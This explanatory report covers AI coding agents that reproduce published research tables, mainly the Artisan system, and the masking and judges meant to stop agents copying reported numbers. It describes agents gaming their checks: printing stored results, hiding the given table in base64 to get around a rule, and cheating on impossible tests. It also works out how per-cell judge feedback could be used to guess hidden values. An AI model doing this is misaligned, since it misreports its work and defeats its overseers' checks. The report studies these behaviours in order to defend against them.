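# Reproducing published results with AI coding agents, and keeping them from copying the reported numbers

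## What does it mean for an AI agent to reproduce a published table?

Computational reproduction means obtaining a study's published results again by running its released code on its released data. A successful reproduction shows only that these materials lead to the printed numbers, not that the study was well designed or that its conclusions hold elsewhere. The work is slow because research code often has missing instructions, outdated libraries and file paths that exist only on the author's machine. Since about 2024, researchers have been trying to give this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes commands, reads their output and writes further commands until it has a result to submit.

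Some of these researchers have an agent reproduce one results table at a time. The agent receives a paper, one table from it and a link to the authors' files, and has to regenerate the numbers. In *Artisan*, Baek and Pradel (2026) built such an agent for software engineering research, and it produced acceptable reproductions of 44 out of 60 tables. The word "acceptable" needs explaining, since an agent could copy the numbers from the paper. The authors' files, and the way computer scientists already check them by hand, are a useful starting point for deciding what should count.

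### Artifacts and their badges

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computing conferences and journals, defines an *artifact* as a digital object that authors created for a study or that the study's experiments generated. Its training page for peer reviewers, *Artifact Review and Badging*, lists software systems, scripts that run experiments, input datasets, raw data and analysis scripts as examples. In practice, people use the word for the whole bundle of code, data and instructions that comes with a paper, and that is its meaning here.

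Many conferences review these bundles separately from the papers. According to *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results*, a tutorial by Beyer and Winter (2025), the practice started at the software engineering conference FSE in 2011 and the programming languages conference OOPSLA in 2013, and about twenty conferences had adopted it by 2023. A committee of junior and senior researchers downloads each artifact, tries to install and run it, writes to the authors when something breaks, and awards badges. Beyer and Winter recommend three reviewers per artifact and about three artifacts per reviewer. The limit is sensible, since Baek and Pradel cite reports that one artifact can take eight to ten hours, often longer than reviewing the paper itself.

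The badges certify less than a reader might assume. *Artifacts Available* means that the files are in a permanent public archive. Under the criteria of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, the files need not work, and even an artifact that partly contradicts the paper can in principle earn the badge. *Artifacts Evaluated* has two grades. For *Functional*, reviewers must find the artifact documented, consistent with the paper, reasonably complete and possible to run. For *Reusable*, they must also find it good enough for others to build on.

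Only a third family, *Results Validated*, concerns whether somebody else obtained the paper's main results, and the usual review rarely awards it. The International Conference on Software Engineering's (ICSE) *Call for Artifacts Submissions* for 2027 restricts it to older papers and requires a separate peer-reviewed publication that reports the reproduction. A new paper with a Reusable badge has therefore passed a check that its scripts run, but possibly nobody has compared each table with the scripts' output.

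An artifact can run without reproducing the paper's results. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (Muttakin, Mondal and Roy, 2026) describes an attempt to run 100 artifacts from ICSE papers of 2015 to 2024. After about 650 person-hours of work, 40 artifacts ran fully, and 14 of those reproduced the original results. The sample was not limited to papers with badges, so the figures do not measure how well badges work. But the paper also describes an ICSE 2023 artifact that held both the Available and the Reusable badge and still crashed with critical errors when an outside user tried it. A badge also reflects the artifact's condition only at the time of review, and software can stop working later.

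### Reproduction and replication

ACM sorts repeated experiments by who does the repeating and with what. Its terms for the last two cases changed places in 2020:

| Who repeats the experiment, and with what | ACM term since 2020 | ACM term before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, same setup | Repeatability | Repeatability |
| Different team, same setup | Reproducibility | Replicability |
| Different team, different setup | Replicability | Reproducibility |

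For computational work, "same setup" means the authors' own artifact, and "different setup" means one the second team developed independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) says ACM swapped "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. Badges from before mid-May 2020 keep the old sense, so "Results Replicated" on a 2019 paper means what "Results Reproduced" means today.

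In social science, as *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains, a reproduction uses the same data and methods as the original study, while a replication applies the same methods to new data. By this definition, an economist who collects a new sample and runs the original script on it has replicated the study, though ACM's stricter definition would also require independently written code. The two vocabularies largely agree on reproduction, the task here, which means obtaining the results again from the authors' own code and data. Below, replication means obtaining them with a newly built setup, for example with code that an agent writes from the paper's text.

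The boundary between reproduction and replication is not sharp, because an agent can start with some of a paper's code and write the rest. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) took the code of four machine learning papers, deleted one or more essential functions, and asked agents to write the missing parts and run the experiments. The task ranges from reproduction, when nothing is deleted, to replication, when everything is. Even small deletions made it hard for the models of early 2025. The best of them passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. A replication score is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent reproduces results, and vice versa.

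### Agents, scaffolds, containers and judges

A language model on its own only produces text. In a coding agent, the model writes a command, surrounding software called the *scaffold* runs it on a computer and adds the output to the record that the model sees, and the model writes the next command. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still see and when it must stop. The scaffold's design can matter a great deal. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported significant gains from adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, to reproduction tasks without changing the underlying models.

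The agent usually works inside a *container*, a package that holds a program together with the system files and libraries it needs, so that it behaves the same way on another machine. Docker is the best-known tool for building one. Containers let people run software whose original environment is no longer available. In 2025, Muttakin and colleagues could not find a machine with the 2012 operating system that one artifact required, so they recreated that system in Docker. If the agent's script runs in a fresh container, it does not depend on files left over from the agent's session, because the container has none of them.

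Researchers also use a language model as a judge to assess a piece of work against a set of criteria. This suits questions that no simple program can settle. A few lines of code can compare two numbers, but deciding whether a script computed its number or merely printed it requires reading the script, which the judge can misread.

### A rating, a set of answers or a script

Reproduction agents differ in what they hand back at the end, and this determines how much of their work a user can check.

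Some return a rating. In the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, the agent receives a social science paper as a PDF, the authors' code and data, and a list of major findings such as particular tables and figures. It returns a single score:

- 1 if the major findings are irreproducible;
- 2 if the code contains minor errors or inconsistencies that leave the findings standing;
- 3 if the analysis is right but the paper has small reporting problems, such as a value of 3.848 that its authors rounded to 3.85 and then again to 3.9;
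- 4 if the major findings are fully reproducible.

The benchmark's makers can grade such a score because they chose 112 papers for which human experts had already published reproduction reports. A user who needs the agent has no such report. They get one digit for a paper with, on average, five major findings, and would have to read the agent's log to find out which table caused the problem.

A rating agent can produce more than a score. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into an execution stage and a scoring stage. During execution, the agents edit copies of the original scripts so that every table and figure is saved to a file, including those that the scripts would otherwise only display on screen. The scoring stage compares these files with images of the tables and figures in the paper. Along with the score, the user receives the regenerated files, the logs,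 a record of the changes and a report for each finding, and can compare a regenerated table with the printed one. This is a real improvement, although the evidence is spread over many files from a single run.

Other agents return numbers or short answers. In the benchmark *SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the agent sets up a little-known research repository, runs an experiment and reports the resulting metrics, which the researchers compare with a hired expert's answer. They also look for "landmarks" in the output, such as a message that training has finished, as evidence that the agent ran a given step. As they point out, a landmark is weak evidence of correctness, because training with the wrong settings also finishes.

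In CORE-Bench, an agent answers questions about the output of a paper's code, typically something like the test accuracy of a neural network after epoch 10, and enters its answers in a structured file. At the easy level, the agent already has the output of a successful run and only needs to find the right value in it. At the medium level, it has a recipe for building the container, and at the hard level it has only the README, the instruction file that comes with the code. Siegel and colleagues ran each artifact three times by hand and graded the answers against those runs. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can run the code and read its output. It does not test the paper's own figures and was not meant to. A user can compare each answer with the paper, which is far more informative than a rating, but cannot tell from the answers alone where the agent got them.

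Artisan returns a *reproduction script*, a program that regenerates the table from the artifact and runs without the agent. The script may call the authors' code, run several of their programs in the right order, or repair a part that no longer works, such as an obsolete container recipe. If the authors supplied a program that produces the whole table, a script that calls it is enough. A user can read the script line by line, run it again next year, or change an input and see whether the numbers change. Baek and Pradel see a further advantage when the script's results differ from the paper's. People tend to blame the agent for a bad rating or a wrong answer, but a short program that anyone can run gives them something definite to examine. They are right, provided that somebody reads the script, because a script that only prints the published numbers would also produce the table when run.

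### Why a matching number proves little

For all three kinds of output, the correct answer is public in the paper, and very often in the artifact as well. ICSE requires authors to include a PDF of the accepted paper in the artifact, and suggests that the README list commands for the main results "along with any expected outputs or result files". These show a human reviewer what a successful run looks like, but they also let an agent copy the numbers without running the experiment. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in the agent Claude Code on ten tasks that nobody could reproduce from the supplied files. When the original paper's PDF was added to those files, the agent's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, because it tended to report the printed number when it should have reported that reproduction was impossible.

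An agent's number can match the published one whether the agent reran the entire experiment or computed nothing. Telling these cases apart requires examining the method. Baek and Pradel sort reproduction scripts into three classes by how much of the original work they redo.

**Copied results.** In one example, an agent has to reproduce Table 2 of the paper on Unimocg, a system for building call graphs, which are maps of which parts of a program call which others. The artifact includes a summary file from the original run, `summary_results_fingerprint.txt`, and the agent's script only prints that file with `cat`. The numbers match perfectly, but the call-graph software never runs. A script that takes the values from the paper or has them hardcoded also belongs in this class.

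**Last-mile reproduction.** For Table 3 of a 2024 paper by Wallner and colleagues, the script starts the authors' container and runs their program `parse_all_results_timeouts.py` on a folder of stored raw results. This reruns the analysis that generates the table, but not the experiment that produced the raw results.

A **full reproduction** is the most complete kind possible, from generating the data to filling in the table. The script for Table 2 of the same paper installs an older version of a numerical library, runs the authors' tool on an example named "ping pong" to generate new raw results, and then calls the program that analyses them. This counts as a full reproduction even though the script covers only one example.

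Baek and Pradel reject copied results and accept the other two. Accepting last-mile scripts is the debatable choice, because such a script uses the stored raw data without checking it. If the original tool had a bug, or the stored data came from a different version of the tool, the table would still match. They accept these scripts partly because a full rerun of some experiments takes hundreds of hours, as it would for Wallner's Table 3, and requiring one would leave such tables unchecked. They also consider the later analysis worth checking for its own sake, because this can reveal a wrong formula or a value mistyped into the paper without a rerun. Half of the 60 reference scripts they prepared for their benchmark are last-mile.

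Social scientists would find it normal for a reproduction to reuse the original data. Hu and colleagues define their task as starting from the raw data without collecting any of it again, and for a survey or a field experiment it is hard to see what else a reproduction could do.

The line between last-mile and copied is harder to draw, because stored data can be more or less finished. It can range from raw records of each run, which still need analysis, to a file with the final table, which needs none. One of Baek and Pradel's reference scripts falls somewhere between. It reproduces a table by Drosos and colleagues with a single command, which reads `rq1a.csv` from a folder named `results`. The only way to tell whether such a script analyses data or fetches an answer is to read the code that the command calls and see how much it does between the file and the table.

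## How does an agent turn a paper and its artifact into a working script?

Baek and Pradel released their paper on Artisan in February 2026 as *Artisan: Agentic Artifact Evaluation* and retitled it *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. The February version sets out as an algorithm how Artisan gets from a paper, a table and the artifact's web address to a reproduction script. In outline it goes like this:

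1. Artisan replaces the result digits in the target table with question marks, so that the agent sees the layout but not the answers. It also downloads the artifact.
2. The model writes a short thought about what to do next, and then a command, which the scaffold runs.
3. The agent repeats step 2 until it has written a script, which it submits.
4. The output judge runs the script in a fresh container and compares its numbers with the target table. If the script crashes or the numbers differ, the agent gets feedback and returns to step 2.
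5. If the numbers match, the method judge reads the script. If it finds that the script only copies results, the agent again returns to step 2. Otherwise Artisan accepts the script and stops.

Many coding agents use the cycle of thought, command and output that researchers call ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". Artisan differs from an ordinary agent mainly in what happens at submission. Baek and Pradel describe a run in which an agent working on a table from the Unimocg paper wrote a script with a mistake in awk, a small language for processing text. The agent then printed the phrase that signals completion, which ended the run, and the user would have received a script that crashes. In Artisan, the same submission returns an error message, and the agent can correct the line and submit again.

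An agent that never finds an acceptable script could stay in this loop forever, so Baek and Pradel cap each run at 30 steps and 1 US dollar. Their benchmark also allows eight hours per table, because many software engineering experiments are slow, particularly those that observe other programs while they run. CORE-Bench allows 45 minutes per task, and the benchmark of Hu and colleagues allows two hours. With GPT-5.1, the model that gave Artisan its best results, an average run took 48 minutes and cost $0.45. In the longer runs, commands and experiments took most of the time, and the language model took little.

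Artisan used up its 30 steps on 16 of the 60 tables. The plain version of mini-swe-agent, the simple coding agent on which Artisan builds, did so on only six, because it stops at its first submission even if that submission is wrong. Baek and Pradel conclude that agents lose more by stopping too early than by running out of steps. This is convincing for mini-swe-agent but doubtful for Artisan, which also failed on 16 tables. A loop that ends only when a submission is accepted or the steps run out would tend to produce that match. A higher limit might have let Artisan reproduce some of those tables, but not all, because in a few cases it was trying to match numbers that the released files can no longer produce.

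### Getting hold of the files

An agent needs the artifact's files before it can run anything. Authors usually put them in a public archive such as Zenodo or Figshare, or on the code-hosting site GitHub. The address in the paper typically leads to a web page about the artifact, so the agent has to work out how to get the files from there.

In one run, an agent tried to download all the files on a Zenodo page at once by adding a guessed ending to the page's address. Zenodo has no such link, so it returned a "Page not found" web page. The download command saved that page as `artifact.zip` and finished without an error, so the agent assumed the download had worked. It noticed the problem only when its next command, which was meant to list the archive's contents, failed because the file was not a ZIP file.

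Any competent agent will recover from this, but each wrong guess and each attempt to diagnose it uses up a step. Baek and Pradel therefore wrote a download helper that needs only the artifact's address. It gets a list of files from the archive, downloads each one and keeps a copy to avoid downloading it again. Then it looks for files whose names begin with "README", including inside ZIP and TAR archives, because the instructions are often packed with the code. The helper works with Zenodo, Figshare and GitHub. The paper's algorithm places the download before the loop, while its text says the agent can call the helper. This difference changes the step count by a step or so at most.

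The helper does not use AI. For a routine task with a few known variants, a short ordinary program takes less compute than a model's reasoning and involves no guessing.

### A shell and a formatter

Inside the loop, Artisan has two tools. The general one is *bash*, the standard Linux command line, which the agent uses to read files, write files and run programs. Artisan takes it unchanged from mini-swe-agent, whose developers had put a lot of work in 2024 into special tools and interfaces for their better-known SWE-agent. According to the README of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a later release than the one Artisan uses, they found a year later that more capable models no longer needed most of this, so they gave the smaller agent only bash. Baek and Pradel also found that bash was enough for most of the work of reproducing a table. The exception was getting the results into the shape of the table.

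An agent can run the right experiment and still fail, because research code rarely prints its results in the form used in the paper. It may write a long log, a CSV file or a table in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most computer science papers. The output judge, however, compares the script's output with a table in Markdown, a plain-text format that Baek and Pradel chose because language models write it well. In a run they call typical, the agent submitted a script that contained the right commands but did no formatting, and the judge reported a mismatch. The agent displayed its output file, saw the unformatted results, did not recognize the layout as the problem, and displayed the same file again.

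For this, Artisan has a *format tool*, which calls the language model GPT-5 mini. The tool receives the masked table and whatever output the experiment produced, and has to replace the question marks with digits from that output.

Baek and Pradel give the example of ScType, a program that looks for accounting errors in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The target table has one row per project, with the number of annotations in a column headed "A+" and the total number of warnings in a column headed "TW". ScType's log instead mixes these numbers with messages about compiler versions and test groups. It contains the lines "Annotation count: 6" and "Function count: 20" and, a little further down, a line that mentions one warning for a project called MarginSwap. The format tool puts the 6 under "A+" and the 1 under "TW" in the MarginSwap row.

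To do the same with ordinary code, a programmer would have to know that "A+" means annotations, that the table has no place for the function count, and that the annotation count belongs to the project named several lines below it. These things are easy to see when reading the log but tedious to express in awk, and the next artifact will have a different log. A language model suits this job well. It also has little chance to copy the reported numbers, because it sees the masked table and not the printed one. But it cannot tell where the output came from. If the agent gives it a results file that the authors stored in the artifact, the tool will fill in the table from that file too.

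Social science agents face much the same problem, which Zhang and colleagues call the "result capture gap". Their solution in PaperRepro is to edit the scripts so that they save each result to a file. The edited scripts are ordinary code that anybody can rerun, but the user has to check that the edits did not change the analysis. Artisan's format tool can leave the original code unchanged, but it relies on a language model to convert the log into the table.

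### What happens without the format tool

To test the tool's value, Baek and Pradel removed it and reran Artisan with GPT-5.1 on all 60 tables, keeping the judges in place.

| Final script | With format tool | Without format tool |
|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction | 24 | 17 |
| Last-mile reproduction | 20 | 18 |
| Copied results | 2 | 9 |
| Mismatched results | 10 | 13 |
| Script crashes or is missing | 4 | 3 |

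Without the formatter, successes fell from 44 to 35 and the number of scripts that copied the expected results rose from 2 to 9. Mismatches, which a missing formatter would be expected to cause, rose less, from 10 to 13. Baek and Pradel argue that agents left to format the table themselves often copy the expected results, and that the tool reduces copying by making honest formatting easy.

An agent could plausibly copy the reported numbers after its submission is rejected. It has the right numbers in a log, but the judge requires a table. The agent can write code to extract dozens of values and arrange them in rows, which may take several attempts out of a limited number of steps. Or it can find a file that already contains the table, such as the paper or the results checked in with the artifact. Printing that file takes one line, and the numbers and layout are right the first time. The agent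 can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it is looking for a way to get past the rejection, but the table it prints doesn't come from its own experiment.

Successful full reproductions fell by seven, while successful last-mile reproductions fell by two, possibly because a last-mile script often calls the paper's own program for producing the table, so its output is already close to the right shape. Baek and Pradel do not break the results down in this way, and the numbers are small. Each version of Artisan had one run per table, so the results for a table or two could have differed by chance. The rise from 2 to 9 is harder to attribute to chance, although it concerns a single model, and newer models may find the formatting easier.

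In this case, some of the copying stopped when the legitimate route took less work. This result is useful for other tools too, because developers who see an agent copying might otherwise consider only stricter rules or better detection.

### Can the finished script run without a language model?

Baek and Pradel require that a reproduction script run without an agent and contain everything needed to produce the table, including the formatting. Whether the script still needs a language model depends on how the agent used the format tool. If the agent used it only while working and then wrote ordinary formatting code, the script doesn't need one. If the script calls the tool, anyone who reruns it will need access to GPT-5 mini or a substitute.

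Several details suggest that the finished scripts rely on the tool, most clearly that Artisan stores the tool's answers so that the same input always gives the same output. Baek and Pradel added this because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Such variation would matter much more if the tool runs again whenever the judge or a user runs the script than if the agent consulted it only once.

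The example scripts also fit this reading. In the February version, the two scripts for tables by Wallner and colleagues run the authors' programs and send the unformatted output to `repro.log`, while the copying script for Unimocg writes to `repro.txt`. The names suggest that something later turns the log into the table, but the ASE 2026 version weakens this evidence because its full reproduction also writes unformatted output to `repro.txt`. Finally, an agent whose only built-in tool is bash would most naturally call an added tool as a shell command, and a script can contain any shell command that the agent can type.

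It is unclear whether the script formats its own output or Artisan does so afterwards. Either way, someone who runs the script outside Artisan without the format tool may get a log instead of a table.

How much this weakens the claim of independence depends on what the user wants from the script. The experiment still runs without an agent making decisions, and the user can still read every command. They can also look for the 6 and the 1 in the log, which takes a few minutes for a small table. But a model would read the log to fill in the table, and it would not always give the same reading on a rerun. The stored answers help only when the new log is identical to the old one, which never happens if the log includes the time of day or the duration of each step. A user who changes an input will also get a new log, and so a new reading from the model.

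An easy improvement would be to have the agent write a parser after it has used the format tool to see which numbers go where, and submit the parser with the script. The agent could then test the parser against a correct table, although this would take more steps.

### What makes a table easy or hard

Baek and Pradel's 60 reference scripts show roughly how much work it takes to reproduce a table. The judges do not use these scripts, which serve only to prove that every task in the benchmark is possible. The median script has 57 lines and the average has 71.8, excluding blank lines and comments. Only six tables need just one command. Most of the others need several commands, complicated formatting, or repairs to outdated or incorrect code. The agents made mistakes formatting the output even for the table by Drosos and colleagues, which needs only one command.

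The best predictor of an easy table is a README that lists the commands for it. Artisan and two general coding agents, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, all succeeded on the same six tables, and the README clearly explained what to run for five of them. The prompt tells the agents to search the files for mentions of the target table. For Table 3 of the Drosos study, this search leads straight to the relevant part of the README, and the agent then mostly has to run the commands and format the result. Success on these tables is weak evidence of an agent's ability. It does show that authors can make their work far easier to check by adding a few lines to the README.

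When the README is less direct, the agent has to work out which commands depend on which others. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) presents ArtifactCopilot, a system that converts the README into a graph of these dependencies. For example, the command that runs an experiment depends on the one that builds its container. The system then tracks which commands have succeeded and tries to recover from those that fail. On 48 artifacts, its verdicts matched those of human evaluators in 85% of cases, against 33% for the agent Claude Code, and it needed no human help with 45 of them. The graph can't be credited with the whole difference, because the tracking and error recovery presumably helped too. Matching an evaluator's verdict is also different from regenerating a table of numbers.

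An agent may also have to repair software that has aged. A Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds a container, may ask for a package that no longer exists, or for the newest version of one that has since changed. The full reproduction for Wallner and colleagues includes a milder repair of this kind. It uses an older version of NumPy because their code probably does not work with version 2.0 or later. The same script also sets the plotting library to run without a screen, because a container does not have one. Baek and Pradel chose only artifacts that use Docker and that they could get to work themselves, so their results provide little evidence about artifacts as broken as many of those that Muttakin and colleagues tried to run.

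An artifact can also run without crashing and give the wrong numbers. The artifact for AXA, a system for analyzing programs written in more than one language, includes a shell script that counts changed lines of code. The script has a stray plus sign and leaves a term out of a sum. The agents ran it, got incorrect counts and failed to repair it, although the errors involved only a few characters. Because the script didn't crash, they had no error message to help them locate the problem and knew only that some numbers were wrong.

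Old output in the artifact can also mislead an agent. A 2024 study by Bouzenia and Pradel comes with Jupyter notebooks, which store code together with the output of its last run. Some of the stored output no longer matches what the notebooks produce, because part of the original code or data is missing. In such cases, the benchmark's target table contains the numbers the released files produce today. For three of the study's tables, the agents instead tried to recreate the old output, failed the judge's check each time and ran out of steps. Rerunning the notebook worked for two other tables from the study.

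A missing step can be just as hard to notice. Zid and colleagues studied how well people understand certain Python constructs, and two of their tables report p-values adjusted by the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which corrects for running many statistical tests at once. Mini-swe-agent and Artisan both reproduced Table 3, but Artisan was the only agent to reproduce Table 5. For that table, the artifact's R code saves the p-values before adjusting them. Artisan's first script used the saved, unadjusted values, and the output judge rejected it because the p-values did not match. The agent went back to the artifact, worked out that the paper reports adjusted values, and added the correction.

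## How can a judge guide an agent towards numbers it is not shown?

An agent that runs the right commands with one wrong setting still gets a table that looks fine. To find the mistake, it needs its numbers compared with the published ones, which Artisan's output judge does. But a useful reply from the judge depends on the published numbers, so it also reveals something about them. Baek and Pradel therefore hide the numbers from the agent at the start and limit what the judge sends back after each attempt.

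### Masking the table

While developing Artisan, Baek and Pradel found that agents given the published table sometimes used it as their source. In one run, the agent mentioned in its reasoning an instruction not to put the table's text in the script. It decided to embed an encoded copy "to avoid embedding the exact table text directly in the script". It used base64, a standard scheme that rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "15" becomes "MTU=". When run, the script would decode the string and print the table the agent had been given.

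The agent followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. A longer rule could have banned encodings too, but an agent can store a number in many other ways, for example as a sum. Masking works better because it removes the numbers from the prompt, so the agent has none to encode.

Three rows from the table for ScType, the accounting checker for smart contracts, show what masking does:

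| Project | A+ in the paper | TW in the paper | A+ after masking | TW after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolTogether | 15 | 1 | ?? | ? |
| Tracer | 10 | 1 | ?? | ? |
| Yield Micro | 4 | 1 | ? | ? |

The mask hides only the digits of the results. The agent still sees the title, the project names and the column headings, so it knows where each number belongs. It also sees how many digits each number has, which helps with honest work. If a script counts 150 annotations for PoolTogether, the agent can tell that the count is wrong without submitting anything, because the masked number has only two digits.

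Masking hides only the target table. The agent still has the rest of the paper, whose text may repeat some of the results, and the artifact, which may contain all of them.

### What the judge sends back

When the agent submits a script, the output judge runs it in a fresh container and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Static error:** the script is missing from the expected place, or a syntax error keeps it from running.
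- **Runtime error:** the script starts but then fails, as the one with the faulty awk line did.
- **Mismatched results:** the script finishes, but its results differ from the target table.
- **Success:** the script finishes and its results match, within whatever tolerance the judge allows.

The two error verdicts leak nothing about the published numbers, because any program that runs the script could return them without those numbers. Only the comparison of results uses the hidden table, so the design of the mismatch message matters most.

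Baek and Pradel illustrate this message with a table by Drosos and colleagues that counts resolved and unresolved calls:

| Calls | Published | Script's output | Feedback to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 7,799,929 | 7,799,929 | 7,799,929 |
| Unresolved | 260,249 | 168,482 | ???,??? |

The agent's own script has just printed the first number, so the agent learns only that the number is right. The judge reveals or masks each cell as a whole. For example, the published and regenerated counts of unresolved calls both have a 6 as their second digit, but the judge masks that digit along with the others.

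The agent can conclude that its script handles the resolved calls correctly and that it should look at how the artifact counts the unresolved ones. It does not find out whether 168,482 is too high or too low. A human colleague who had the paper would probably mention that the count is about 92,000 short, which would help a lot but nearly reveal the reported number.

Feedback in ordinary language can explain more, but it is harder to keep free of answers. In one condition of *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how well language models use corrections, a strong model comments on another model's wrong answers. The comments may explain solution steps, but the researchers mask the final answer, which for multiplication problems means any standalone numerical answer. Even so, a comment that explains every step can leave the model being corrected with almost nothing to work out. The study's simplest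 condition avoids this problem because the model is told only that its answer was incorrect. Artisan's mismatch message falls between the two, since it locates the error but does not explain it.

### The unadjusted p-values

Baek and Pradel's main example of this feedback is Table 5 from Zid and colleagues. Artisan's first script for the table used unadjusted p-values. Such a script runs without errors and prints plausible numbers, so without the judge, the agent would have had no obvious reason to check it again. The agent added the missing Benjamini-Hochberg correction only after the judge rejected the p-values.

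The Benjamini-Hochberg correction shows how much a pattern of right and wrong cells can reveal. For *m* tests, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the *i*-th smallest by *m*/*i*. If a result is then larger than the result for a larger p-value, the method lowers it to that value. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 become 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30. The largest p-value never changes, because its multiplier is *m*/*m*, or 1. If a table lists all the tests in a group, an agent that submits raw values will see the largest one confirmed and smaller ones masked, and a statistician might recognize the correction from that alone. A judge that returned only "fail" could not have revealed such a pattern. It is unknown whether Artisan's agent noticed one.

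An agent can also use this kind of feedback to search for the published numbers. An agent told that its p-values are wrong could try one correction after another until the judge accepts the table. This would have been harmless for Table 5, since the paper reports values adjusted by this method. But when a paper doesn't describe a step, a match after many attempts is weaker evidence that the authors did the same thing. When the published number is wrong, the search leads the agent towards the error.

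### What happens without the output judge

Baek and Pradel also ran Artisan with GPT-5.1 on all 60 tables without the output judge.

| Result | With output judge | Without output judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction | 24 | 13 |
| Last-mile reproduction | 20 | 14 |
| Copied results | 2 | 1 |
| Mismatched results | 10 | 19 |
| Runtime error | 4 | 13 |
| Average cost per table | $0.45 | $0.28 |
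| Average time per table | 48 minutes | 12.3 minutes |

Without the judge, successes fell from 44 to 27. An agent can run its own script before submitting it and see whether it crashes, but these results suggest that it often doesn't, or that it ignores what it sees. Each run was cheaper without the judge only because the agent stopped sooner. The total cost per reproduced table was about 61 cents with the judge and 62 cents without it, so the additional successes cost no more than the others. Running time per success was longer with the judge, at about 65 minutes compared with 27 without it.

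Removing the output judge in the test took away both the error messages the agent gets on submission and the comparison with the hidden numbers. Runtime errors and mismatches each rose by nine. A simple program that runs the script and returns any error message could have prevented many of the crashes without access to the published table, although some of the repaired scripts would have printed wrong numbers. The comparison with the target table probably accounts for roughly half of the improvement, but nobody has measured this.

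A judge also helps only if the model acts on its feedback. When Artisan used the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, 17 of the 60 final scripts still had a static error, compared with none when it used GPT-5.1.

Baek and Pradel did not test a judge that returns only pass or fail, but there is some evidence from other tasks on how much such a verdict helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. After each submission, the model was told whether its answer was correct in some runs, and only that it had been saved in the others.

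On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with the verdict and 9.3 without it. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with the verdict and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found that the verdict had no significant effect on success in the other three benchmarks in this comparison. Reproducing a table is more like the software tasks, because the agent can run commands and learn from their output, so a bare verdict might add fairly little and the cell-by-cell detail might help more. Some of the large gain on the exam may also have come from trying one plausible short answer after another, since it took about 13 submissions to reach 90% of that gain.

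Repeated rejection can also encourage cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing multiple submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across the models tested from 33% to 38%, while the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Giving models a way to stop and ask for a human lowered cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Artisan's loop has no such option, so an agent working on a table that the released files cannot produce keeps receiving rejections until it runs out of steps or money, or finds another way to get the numbers.

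### How much the feedback leaks

An agent could use the judge to guess the numbers in the table without running the experiment. Baek and Pradel do not estimate how well this would work. The figures below are this report's calculations, based on the rules in their paper, and not measurements of any agent.

Artisan allows an agent 30 steps. One agent wrote and submitted a script in a single step, using one command, so an agent that did nothing else could make up to 30 guesses.

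Masking a one-digit cell gives almost no protection. The agent can submit a script that prints 0 in every such cell, and the judge confirms the cells where 0 is correct. The next script prints 1 in those cells, and so on. Nine submissions recover every one-digit cell in the table, however many there are, because any cell still masked after the digits 0 to 8 must be a 9. The tenth submission can then be the finished table.

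Longer numbers are much safer. If a whole number has *d* digits and *d* is at least 2, its first digit cannot be 0, so the mask leaves 9 × 10^(*d*−1) possible values. With every value equally likely, the chances are:

| Masked cell | Possible values | Chance of finding the value in 30 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| ? | 10 | 100% |
| ?? | 90 | 33% |
| ??? | 900 | 3% |
| ???,??? | 900,000 | 0.003% |

These chances are for one cell, but a script passes only if every cell is right. If a table has ten two-digit cells with unrelated values, the chance of finding all ten within 30 submissions is about one in 59,000.

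Masking the 6 in the table by Drosos and colleagues matters because a judge that revealed each correct digit would let the agent recover the whole table. The agent could submit 000,000, then 111,111, and so on, and ten submissions would give it every digit of every number. With feedback per cell, the agent can confirm 260,249 only by submitting exactly that number.

Real tables are easier to guess than these figures suggest, because their values are not equally likely. A p-value printed to two decimal places has only 101 possible values, and most published ones are probably small. If a column has a total, the agent can calculate the last missing entry. An agent that has run the experiment can also start from its own result, which is far more practical than guessing a table from nothing. Suppose its script gives 47 where the paper has 49. The agent could reach 49 in four more submissions by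 trying 46, 48, 45 and 49, and it could adjust every other wrong cell in those same submissions.

A single pass or fail for the whole table reveals much less than feedback on each cell. Twenty one-digit cells can be filled in 10^20 ways, and 30 failed submissions rule out only 30 of them. With feedback on each cell, an agent can find every value in ten submissions by trying each digit in all the cells at once. But with a single verdict, one wrong value among dozens would get the same fail as a table that is entirely wrong, so the agent with the unadjusted p-values would not have known which column to check.

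### Lessons from hidden test sets

Machine learning competitions have a similar problem. The organizers publish test examples but withhold the correct labels. Competitors submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to learn the hidden labels from the scores alone. Suppose every label is 0 or 1. The attacker submits many random lists of labels and keeps those that get at least half the labels right. For each example, the attacker takes the majority vote of the remaining lists. Each of these lists tends to agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one.

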